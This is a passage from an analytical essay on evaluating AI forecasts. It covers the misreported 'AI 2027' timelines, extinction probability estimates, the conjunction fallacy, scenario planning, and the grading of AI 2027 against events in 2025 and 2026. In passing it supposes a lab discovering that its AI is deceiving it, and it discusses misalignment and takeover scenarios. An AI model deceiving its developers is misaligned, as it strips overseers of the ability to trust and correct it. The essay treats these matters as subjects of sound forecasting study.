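On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's website clarifying that 2027 had been their mode, not their median. On 31 December they released a new forecasting model with longer estimates. A week later, the Guardian reported that an expert had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in an article that also appeared as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The trade press followed with TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). The Croatian site tportal retold the Guardian's story under a subheading that translates as "2027 should have been that year", but correctly explained in the paragraph below that 2027 was only the most likely estimate.

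The business magazine Inc. exaggerated the scenario most. Its article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opened by claiming that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, humanity dies in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied on 27 January 2026 that its authors had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. It said that several articles had compared their old mode, the year they had thought most likely, with a figure that the new model produced from median settings. Some articles had also attributed the model website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's settings. A reader who compared the 2027 in the scenario's title with the reported new date for superintelligence, about 2034,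 would have seen a delay of seven years. The forecasters' medians for AGI had moved by less, Kokotajlo's from 2028 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

Alexander's launch post had already given the later medians in April 2025, so this defence is more than an after-the-fact excuse. But the authors concede that they had not shown their old medians or their new mode very prominently, while 2027 was in the title. Lifland told AXRP that the name had helped focus people on the timeline more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed if 2027 wasn't the team's median.

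If 2027 ended without AGI, whether that would count as a failure depends on which reading of the title is right. The table assumes this outcome and compares a sceptic, who had given AGI by then a 2% chance, with four people who all said "2027" but meant different things by it. The second of the four uses the invented probabilities above.

| What "2027" meant | Probability of arrival by the end of 2027 | Brier score if it has not arrived | Likelihood ratio against the sceptic |
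|---|---|---|---|
| It could happen by then | Not stated | None | None |
| It is the most likely single year | 28% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| It is the median | 50% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| It is a deadline, held with 95% confidence | 95% | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Suppose a reader had initially trusted each person as much as the sceptic. The reader should now consider the person with the deadline about one-twentieth as credible as the sceptic, and the person with the median half as credible. The person who meant the mode would still be about three-quarters as credible, because their forecast had made the absence of AGI the more likely outcome. But they gave only an 18% chance that AGI would still not exist at the end of 2040, so they would lose much more credibility if that happened.

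This calculation needs more than the mode, because "2027 is the most likely year" can be true whether a forecaster gives that year 18% or 60%. If *AI 2027* had given only its title and the explanation that 2027 was the mode, its forecast would have been nearly as hard to prove wrong as a statement that something "could" happen. A fair grader should instead score the full distributions in the supplements.

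### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe: 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10 to 25% from Amodei and 10 to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. None of the numbers in the list comes with a date, whereas "could happen by 2027" gives a date but no probability. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

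The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree and argue that governments should not base policy on such guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no such class for human extinction caused by AI. People have proposed using the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but neither provides much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Records of harm from AI don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk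 estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems, which are not the ones people fear.

Another way to estimate a probability is to derive it from a theory, as scientists can for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency falls as size rises, and can calculate roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. No accepted theory of this kind exists for technological progress and how governments respond to it.

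That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster can have a relevant record that would justify trusting theirs. Being excellent at predicting elections, for example, doesn't make someone more credible when they predict that aliens will land within a year. Extinction forecasts also take too long to score. Forecasters' estimates vary widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 0.38%. The participants tried hard to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

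Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it, while G does the same but never reports a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that F is better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of exaggerating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

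That conclusion is too strong, because the huge numbers come largely from the set-up. F and G disagree on only one event in a hundred, so the other 99 add mostly noise. Someone who collected only the rare-event questions could detect G's error much sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%. For extinction, nobody has 300 comparable questions that will resolve in time to be useful, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

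### What happens without the number

The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number still make the judgement. Whether a government restricts AI companies or leaves them alone, it acts as if it has judged whether the risk is small enough to accept. The members of Kent's board all had odds in mind when they approved "serious possibility", and the phrase only hid how much those odds differed. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk, which compares the probability of catastrophe with and without the restrictions. A commenter on their essay asks how they can be confident of this if forecasts are so unreliable.

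They could answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a government, but it only settles who has to justify a judgement, and someone still has to make one. They also largely accept that unique events can have probabilities. They object that "10%" from a forecaster's gut looks the same on paper as 10% from an insurer's records, and that officials may then multiply the forecaster's figure by billions of lives to justify drastic measures. The reply doesn't answer this complaint. They would rather have policies that make sense across a wide range of risks and a blunt warning in words, such as Kent's bare "possible".

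In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes a compromise in which experts report two figures for AI catastrophe, Belief and Plausibility. He imagines a die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, they might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. Belief is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star, and Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. Lohn wants both figures because a single estimate of 25% could come from someone with firm evidence or from someone who knows almost nothing. In his example of someone who knows almost nothing, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%.

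That would tell an official much more about where an estimate came from, but it would not make the estimate easier to test. Someone who reports a range from 0.1% to 99.7% has honestly described their ignorance, but later events can hardly count against them. Neither the Brier nor the logarithmic score can be calculated unless they also commit to a single probability.

The objections are much weaker for near-term milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting. Earlier benchmarks and models provide a reference class, results arrive within months or a few years, and one person can build a record long enough to check. The remaining difficulty is interpreting the milestone. When they wrote, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had together estimated a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate, but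 the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams, and they thought such a result would mean little for policy.

Nobody can check extinction estimates in time to use them. As with Carlsmith's 5%, survival to the deadline would reveal little, because it would barely favour the median superforecaster's 0.38% over the median expert's 3%. But an extinction estimate usually combines a judgement about when powerful AI will arrive with a judgement about what happens afterwards, and milestones can provide evidence about the first. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so the accuracy of their benchmark forecasts is some evidence about their timelines. The evidence is limited, because people can agree about future scores but disagree about whether high scores mean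 that human-level AI is close.

A forecaster's good record on milestones helps least in predicting what happens after powerful AI arrives. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the forecasters in the 2022 tournament had no quantitative models for this step and were speculating much as anyone else would. A probability here is a measure of how worried someone is, and an official should give it no more weight than the reasons that come with it. Stating a number does let other people catch contradictions. Someone who gives superintelligence a 5% chance of existing by 2100 cannot also give a 10% chance that superintelligence will have killed everyone by then, but if they wrote "unlikely" and "a serious possibility" instead, the contradiction could go unnoticed.

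## Narrative detail makes a scenario easier to check and less likely to be true

Adding uncertain events to a story makes it less likely to be true, just as adding a deadline to a claim does. A story can't be more probable than its least probable event. But the added events also make the story easier to check. Readers can hardly compare "AI will become dangerous" with the news, but they can look for the details in *AI 2027*, which include agents that order meals, China's theft of a leading model and a percentage by which AI speeds up research.

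### The arithmetic of a long story

Take a scenario that makes twenty claims, each 90% likely and independent of the others, so that the success of one has no bearing on the rest. The chance that all twenty come true is:

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

The scenario as a whole is therefore 88% likely to be false, even though each claim in it is probably true. The expected number of true claims is about 18, and there is a 99% chance that at least 15 will come true.

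| Number of independent claims | Chance all are true if each is 90% likely | If each is 95% likely | If each is 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

Claims in a real scenario are rarely independent. In *AI 2027*, AI systems that automate coding make the later jump in research speed much more likely. As Carlsmith did with his six premises, a reader should multiply each claim's probability given that the earlier ones came true:

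P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If the other nineteen claims were certain to follow from the first, the chance of all twenty would be 90%, the same as for one. Real scenarios usually fall between this case and full independence. For example, there might be a 90% chance that AI progresses about as fast as the author expects, in which case each claim is 95% likely, and a 10% chance that it progresses more slowly, in which case each is only 45% likely. Each claim is still 90% likely overall, but this dependence raises the chance that all twenty come true from 12% to 32%, and the chance that ten or fewer do from less than 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 13.

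A scenario can be the most likely one at its level of detail and still be very unlikely. Suppose a scenario has five turning points, and each can go three ways with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the author picks the most likely option every time, the resulting scenario has about a 3% chance of coming true, and each of the other 242 possible scenarios is less likely. A critic would be right to call it improbable, but the same criticism applies to any alternative with as much detail.

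For these reasons readers should grade a scenario claim by claim. If they graded it as a whole, a scenario with 18 correct claims out of 20 and a scenario with four would both be false, and the grade would not show which author understood the subject better. But an author can pad a scenario with easy claims, so a grader should compare each claim with what other informed people expected at the time. The claims also differ in importance. The main argument of *AI 2027* could still hold if agents turned out to be bad at ordering meals, but not if AI never sped up AI research. If an author's predictions for 2027 assume that those for 2026 came true, they are conditional forecasts, which are hard to grade if 2026 went differently.

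### Why added detail sounds convincing

People often fail to notice that detail makes a story less probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied the conjunction fallacy, their name for the error of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In their best-known experiment, they described a woman named Linda to 142 students at the University of British Columbia. Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

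The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so the researchers changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of a new group of 75, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Asked which option they would bet on to win $10, 56% of another group chose the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics helped more. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error.

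The detail added in Linda's case fits her personality, while a detail added to a scenario is more often a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey. Most (58%) thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the question combined the first man's heart attack with a second, unrelated man being over 55. An extra event seems to be most persuasive when it helps explain another, and scenario authors try to write events that explain each other.

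The researchers then tested forecasts for 1983. Some people estimated the probability of an event, and others estimated the probability of the same event together with a possible cause. The first question in the table went to 245 students. The other two went to 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work.

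| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Average estimate for the event alone | Average estimate with the cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | A Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

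The professionals who were asked about a break in relations preceded by an invasion gave it more than three times the probability that others gave a break for any reason. No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. Readers of a scenario are in the same position, since they usually see one detailed story without the bare outcome beside it.

Tversky and Kahneman found that the error becomes much rarer when a question asks how many people in a group fit each description. Other psychologists have argued that some of the errors are misunderstandings, because participants may take "probable" to mean something closer to "plausible". That may well explain part of the result for Linda, but a reader who mistakes a scenario's plausibility for its probability will still overestimate its chances.

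Mentioning a detail can make a statement seem more likely even when the detail doesn't change the statement's meaning. Tversky and Kahneman asked some students to rate how likely it was that Linda was a bank teller, and asked others how likely it was that she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist. The two statements mean the same thing, but on a nine-point scale the average rating was 3.3 for the first and 3.9 for the second. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), which proposes a way to combine scenarios with forecasts, cites psychological research showing that people who have imagined a scenario tend to consider it more likely and become more prone to see evidence that it is coming true. Someone who has just read *AI 2027* should therefore be a little suspicious of the impression that its scenario is likely or that events are confirming it.

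Tversky and Kahneman also warn of the opposite error. People who judge probabilities by imagining stories tend to underrate outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. If AI could cause a catastrophe by ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has this structure, since they say that the route is hard to predict but the result is easy to predict. Showing that the Sable story is improbable therefore does little to weaken their claim. But they still need to give reasons to think that other routes exist. Routes that all depend on one assumption, such as misalignment, would all fail if it were false.

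### Kokotajlo's case for stories

In an interview with Asterisk about his 2021 story, Kokotajlo accepts that a fully fleshed-out story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims, and that anyone who writes one will get a lot wrong (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). He encourages everyone to do ordinary forecasting, with dates and probabilities, and calls stories "a complement to it rather than a substitute".

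One of Kokotajlo's reasons is that writing each year as a continuation of the last exposes gaps, because the author has to explain how the world gets from one year to the next. Someone might forecast capable AI agents in 2026 and an unchanged job market in 2035, and notice the tension only when they tried to write the years between. Kokotajlo says this can change an author's mind in either direction. The author may find that each step towards a future that seemed crazy makes sense, or that a future that seemed likely has plot holes they can't fix.

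Finding a contradiction that nobody can fix is stronger evidence than finding that a story's steps all make sense. A contradictory sequence of events can't happen, so the contradiction is a good reason to reject the story. If the steps all make sense, that shows only that the story is possible, and the forecasters in Istanbul presumably thought that an invasion followed by a diplomatic break made sense too. Still, a possible route matters to someone who had thought there was none. Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios can help to establish that an outcome is feasible and to set bounds on its probability. If an author decides that one route to catastrophe has a 3% chance, the total chance of catastrophe must be at least 3%, and an earlier estimate of 1% has to go up.

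Writing a story can also raise questions that nobody has asked. Kokotajlo's 2021 story reached a time when huge numbers of people talked to chatbots, so he had to decide how the chatbots would answer when asked whether they had feelings. He told Collier that he thought of the question only because he had got to that part of the story. He guessed that companies would first train chatbots to deny having feelings, and that the market would then favour more interesting and nuanced answers. He now considers this partly right. Writing a story doesn't raise every relevant question, though. He also imagined assistants that play video games with their users, but he didn't work out how expensive it would be for an AI to process the images, or how little extra money the feature would bring in.

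His other reason is that concrete stories help people who are using the same terms to mean different things. AI researchers argue about whether "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, will be fast or slow, and whether the world afterwards will be "unipolar", with one dominant power, or "multipolar", with several. Of two people who both say "slow takeoff", one might mean three years and the other thirty. If each writes a story, they can find the first year in which the stories differ and turn that difference into a forecast that one of them will get wrong.

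According to Collier, many readers thought *AI 2027* felt like science fiction, as she did about parts of it, and asked why they should trust it. Narrative detail makes some readers too confident in a story, but it can also lead others to dismiss the story before they have looked at its claims.

### Scenarios written to prepare people

Sets of planning scenarios such as CFG's belong to an older tradition. According to Scoblic and Tetlock, it began after the Second World War, when planners thinking about nuclear war had no past cases to study. Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at the RAND Corporation, wrote imaginary cases to give planners what he called "ersatz experience".

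Pierre Wack led the best-known business version of this work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell and describes its development in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). In September 1972 his team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two groups. In the first group, oil-producing countries limited their output and prices rose sharply, and the three scenarios differed in how the rest of the world responded. In the second, there was somehow enough oil.

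One scenario in the second group needed what the team called three miracles. Companies had to find plenty of oil in every region at once, producing countries had to pump it as fast as consumers wanted, and nothing could go wrong that would require spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough oil, but thought it very unlikely that all of them would. Even with only three independent regions, the chance would be below 3%. Wack used this low joint probability to challenge Shell's managers, who were planning for steady growth and hadn't noticed how many things had to go right for it to continue.

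The 1972 scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, about two years later than it came, in the autumn of 1973. By then Wack had stopped treating accuracy as the main goal. At first his team had wanted scenarios that would not embarrass them when later compared with reality. But no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the 1972 set, and he concluded that scenarios were of little use unless they changed how managers thought the world worked.

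In the 1973 scenarios, Shell's planners were sure that a disruption would come but didn't know when. They asked managers to prepare for it before, during and after an economic downturn. They also worked out how much the company would regret its preparations if the disruption came five or fifteen years late. An organisation can therefore use an undated warning, as long as it also works out the consequences of a long wait.

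Shell's planners generally avoided naming a favourite scenario. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, a history of Shell's scenario planning by a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, report that managers given three scenarios were tempted to choose the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 the company usually wrote two. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, explains that practitioners at Shell and elsewhere have also opposed attaching probabilities to scenarios. They feared that managers would treat the likeliest scenario as a prediction, and wanted them to consider all the scenarios equally likely and plan for each. Wack, however, called the first group of 1972 scenarios the most likely outcome, and a year later he considered the disruption certain.

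Later events can't prove a set of scenarios wrong if the set, like CFG's, has no probabilities. In 2020 RAND published four scenarios for China in 2050, called "Triumphant", "Ascendant", "Stagnant" and "Imploding". Almost any outcome will roughly fit one of them, and RAND never said that the other three would happen. When planners advise treating scenarios as equally likely, they mean that people should prepare for all of them, not that each of four has a 25% chance, which would be a testable forecast.

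This is not a fault, because such a set should be judged by whether the people who used it made better decisions. The evidence on that is mixed. The account of Shell's success comes largely from people who worked there. The magazine strategy+business reports that most companies find it hard to act on the scenarios they write, and Scoblic and Tetlock note that forecasters complain of a lack of consistent evidence for the benefits. Planners would be at fault if they waited to see which of their four futures came closest and then claimed to have predicted it. Wack has a better claim to credit for predicting the oil crisis, because he committed himself to one group of scenarios beforehand and Shell warned governments about it.

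### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock argue that scenario planning and forecasting have opposite weaknesses. The four China scenarios cover so much that an official can't tell which one to prepare for. A forecaster can estimate the chance that a naval skirmish will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year, but that estimate doesn't show how far China will threaten American interests over the next few decades. Forecasters can't answer the bigger question directly, because it is too vague to settle and because even the best of them do little better than guessing about events three to five years away.

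They propose writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario whose answers would indicate whether events are heading towards it. Skilled forecasters then give each question a probability and update it as news comes in. For "Triumphant China", the suggested questions include whether China would control the Taiwan-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America.

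Precise questions make it harder for analysts to reinterpret events to suit the story they prefer, and a varied set of questions makes it less likely that one dramatic headline will mislead them. The forecasts are also useful before the outcomes are known. For example, the US Navy would want to know immediately if good forecasters raised the chance of a Chinese takeover of Taiwan from 10% to 20%.

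Bayes' rule shows how much an answer should change the estimated probability of a scenario. Suppose an official gives a scenario a 20% chance, and some event is 60% likely if that scenario is under way but only 20% likely otherwise. The official should raise the estimate to 43% if the event happens and lower it to 11% if it doesn't. Answers to several questions can add up to strong evidence, but only if they don't all depend on the same thing.

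By this standard, two of the suggested questions were poor. China did not control the island at the end of 2020, and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023. Neither fact is strong evidence against a triumphant China in 2050, which would hardly have required control of the island or growth above 10% so early. If growth above 10% had a 4% chance on the path to triumph and a 1% chance otherwise, its absence gives a likelihood ratio of 0.97, which is almost no evidence. A useful question has an uncertain answer that is much more probable under one scenario than under the others. Such questions are hard to find when the scenarios look alike for their first few years.

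Other researchers have developed similar methods. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, used crowd forecasts to link current trends to scenarios that matter for policy. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi and Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Hickman of Metaculus, sets out a fuller procedure. Experts break each scenario into the forces that drive it and then into visible signals of those forces. They turn the signals into questions with definite answers and keep the questions whose answers would be most valuable to know. If an answer contradicts one of a scenario's main assumptions, they reconsider the scenario.

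*AI 2027* already includes short-term forecasts, but they would be more informative beside a rival scenario's answers to the same questions. If *AI 2027* and CFG's "The Plateau" both gave probabilities for one agreed measure of AI's effect on research speed in 2026, the result would favor one scenario over the other. Undated accounts could do the same if they specified which earlier events to expect. But this method can't yet help choose between the two endings of *AI 2027*, because they share every event up to the point where the story splits.

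## AI 2027 checked against 2025 and 2026

The events that the two endings of *AI 2027* share begin in mid-2025, so readers could start comparing them with the news within months of publication. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, reports the authors' own comparison and explains their method.

AI 2027 describes in detail how its writers think the future will go. They later check whether events are roughly on that track or heading somewhere else. If they are on track, the writers estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and adjust the timing of the rest of the forecast to match. They express this estimate as a pace-of-progress multiplier, where 1 means events are moving at the scenario's pace, 0.5 means half as fast, and 2 means twice as fast.

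### Working out the pace

OpenAI's valuation is an easy example. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a valuation of $500 billion arrived in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months. A simple calculation, not necessarily the one in the authors' spreadsheet, divides the time the scenario allowed by the time reality took:

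pace = 2 months / 6 months ≈ 0.33

The same formula doesn't work for a level that nobody has reached yet. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real bugs in open-source software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Here a grader can divide the gain that happened by the gain that was due:

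pace = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) ≈ 0.19

The two formulas agree only if progress is steady, which is rare. By the end of 2025, the best score on the same benchmark was 81%, a gain of nine points in about nine months. If "mid-2025" runs to the end of August, the scenario predicted a gain of 13 points in five months. Actual progress was therefore 0.38 times the predicted pace, twice the figure from the summer. Valuations are even more uneven because they jump when investors buy in and stay flat in between.

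The authors rescale the remaining dates by dividing the number of months from publication to each date by the pace. The scenario's takeoff, the passage from fully automated coding to superintelligence, fills 2027, so it starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At a pace of 0.65, their overall result, those become about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

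This rescaling assumes that reality will keep lagging by the same proportion, which the authors doubted. They expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, and after adjusting for this they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. The rescaling also assumes that a slow start means a slow takeoff. A late valuation in 2025 doesn't imply that AI systems, once they can automate research, will take one and a half times as long to reach superintelligence. At the time, Kokotajlo expected coding to be automated in 2029, later than the rescaled date, but he expected the takeoff after that to last only about a year.

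### The February 2026 grades

The overall figure of 0.65 is an average of very different results.

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of the leading company, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months, in the authors' estimate |
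| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it was at the start |

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would be 88% by the end of the year, which was seven points too high, and they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. The scenario's benchmark error is therefore weak evidence that its authors understood AI worse than their peers did, and their revenue forecast was more accurate.

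The last row of the table matters most to the scenario, in which AI brings superintelligence within two years by speeding up research, but it is also the row with the least solid measurement. The authors judged that reality was behind the scenario mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. A randomised trial by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that experienced open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools from that period. A grader who kept the original starting estimate would have reached a different result from the same events.

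The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. As predicted, AI agents that could book a trip appeared in mid-2025 and struggled to gain wide use. Coding agents took on larger jobs, but the scenario also described people giving them instructions through Slack or Teams, which few did. Many of these predictions were easy to get right. The authors say that their account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it, and call it "an easy one". A reader commenting on the grades also complained that *AI 2027* had predicted "frequently" updated models without saying how often.

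One of AI 2027's qualitative misses, the size of the leading company's lead, matters more than a multiplier can show. A company that is three to nine months ahead can pause for a while if it discovers that its AI is deceiving it, and still keep its lead. If its rivals are two months behind or less, it would probably lose the lead by pausing. A smaller lead therefore makes the "slowdown" ending harder to reach, even though it doesn't make the scenario slower.

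### How much depends on the grader

AI 2027 fixed its predictions in advance, but not the rule for combining them. Its authors grouped 15 quantitative predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 0.58 and 0.66 depending on the type of average. Averaging the predictions directly gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so a direct average gives that subject nearly half the weight.

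| Multiplier | Source | Takeoff would start | Superintelligence would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scenario itself | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 0.84 | Median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 | Mean of the 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | The authors' overall figure | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.58 | Lowest category average | April 2028 | End of 2029 |

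The authors have a good reason for using categories. They are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI systems will be able to do with it, so evidence about abilities deserves more weight. Their choice also made the scenario look worse. Still, averaging the 15 predictions directly would have put the start of the takeoff four to seven months earlier than their overall figure does.

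The result on time horizons depended even more on the grader's choice. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The authors used METR's horizons for coding tasks at an 80% success rate. These were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the authors' April 2025 graph, which contained an error. Anyone grading the authors as forecasters should use 0.66, because readers saw that curve. For rescaling the scenario's dates, the corrected trajectory makes more sense, because it follows from the assumptions the authors meant to use.

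The authors graded their own forecasts, so an outside check is useful. In October 2025, a reader of the scenario checked its forecasts for that August in *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on a revised version of OSWorld, the computer-use test for which *AI 2027* had forecast 65%. A few days later, an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% on the revised OSWorld. The reader concluded that the predictions were late "by weeks, not months". Taking five months instead of four is a pace of 0.8, so this assessment was more favourable to the scenario than the authors' own.

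Much of the difference comes from how the score is measured. Claude Opus 4.1 got 74.5% in the authors' grading but about 80% in the reader's, which counted results from many parallel attempts with software picking the best one. With a starting score of 72%, the first result gives a pace of 0.19 and the second gives 0.62. A commenter on the post also objected to the starting score, because the highest score on the benchmark's own website when *AI 2027* came out was 65.4%. From there, even 74.5% gives a pace of 0.46. The same commenter calculated from the parallel-attempt scores that progress had been 33% slower than forecast since the spring, or more than 60% slower judging by the most recent four months.

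These disputes provide little evidence about whether the scenario's later chapters are right. Another commenter pointed out that even a hardcore sceptic would probably not have missed the mid-2025 scores by much more than AI 2027 did, since the forecasts were written only a few months ahead. A third agreed with most of the technical predictions up to the end of 2026 and disagreed only from the point where AI systems begin to do research without people. The events of 2025 were about as likely on that sceptic's view as on AI 2027's, so they give almost no reason to favour either.

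### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and concluded that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the pace it described. At that rate, the takeoff would start between March and October 2027, by the same division as before.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had published probability distributions from their forecasting model. Even the most aggressive, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

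The five months refer only to the speed-up due to AI, while the 70 to 90% covered the scenario's predictions as a whole. The November estimate doesn't change whether Anthropic's valuation or some benchmark was late in August. But the speed-up drives the rest of the scenario, and a high enough speed-up could soon make up for delays elsewhere.

It may seem odd that 1.7 is ahead of schedule, since in *AI 2027* the speed-up reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. But the scenario's figure applies to research on software, whereas 1.7 applies to all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power. Suppose half of ordinary progress comes from computing power and AI doesn't affect that half. Then the other half has to move 2.4 times as fast to make progress as a whole 1.7 times as fast:

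0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7

On the same assumption, the scenario's 1.9 would speed up progress as a whole by only 1.45.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The November estimate is based mostly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 people there. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

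METR's main evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark results into one score, modelled on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The blogger Zvi quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the reviewers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

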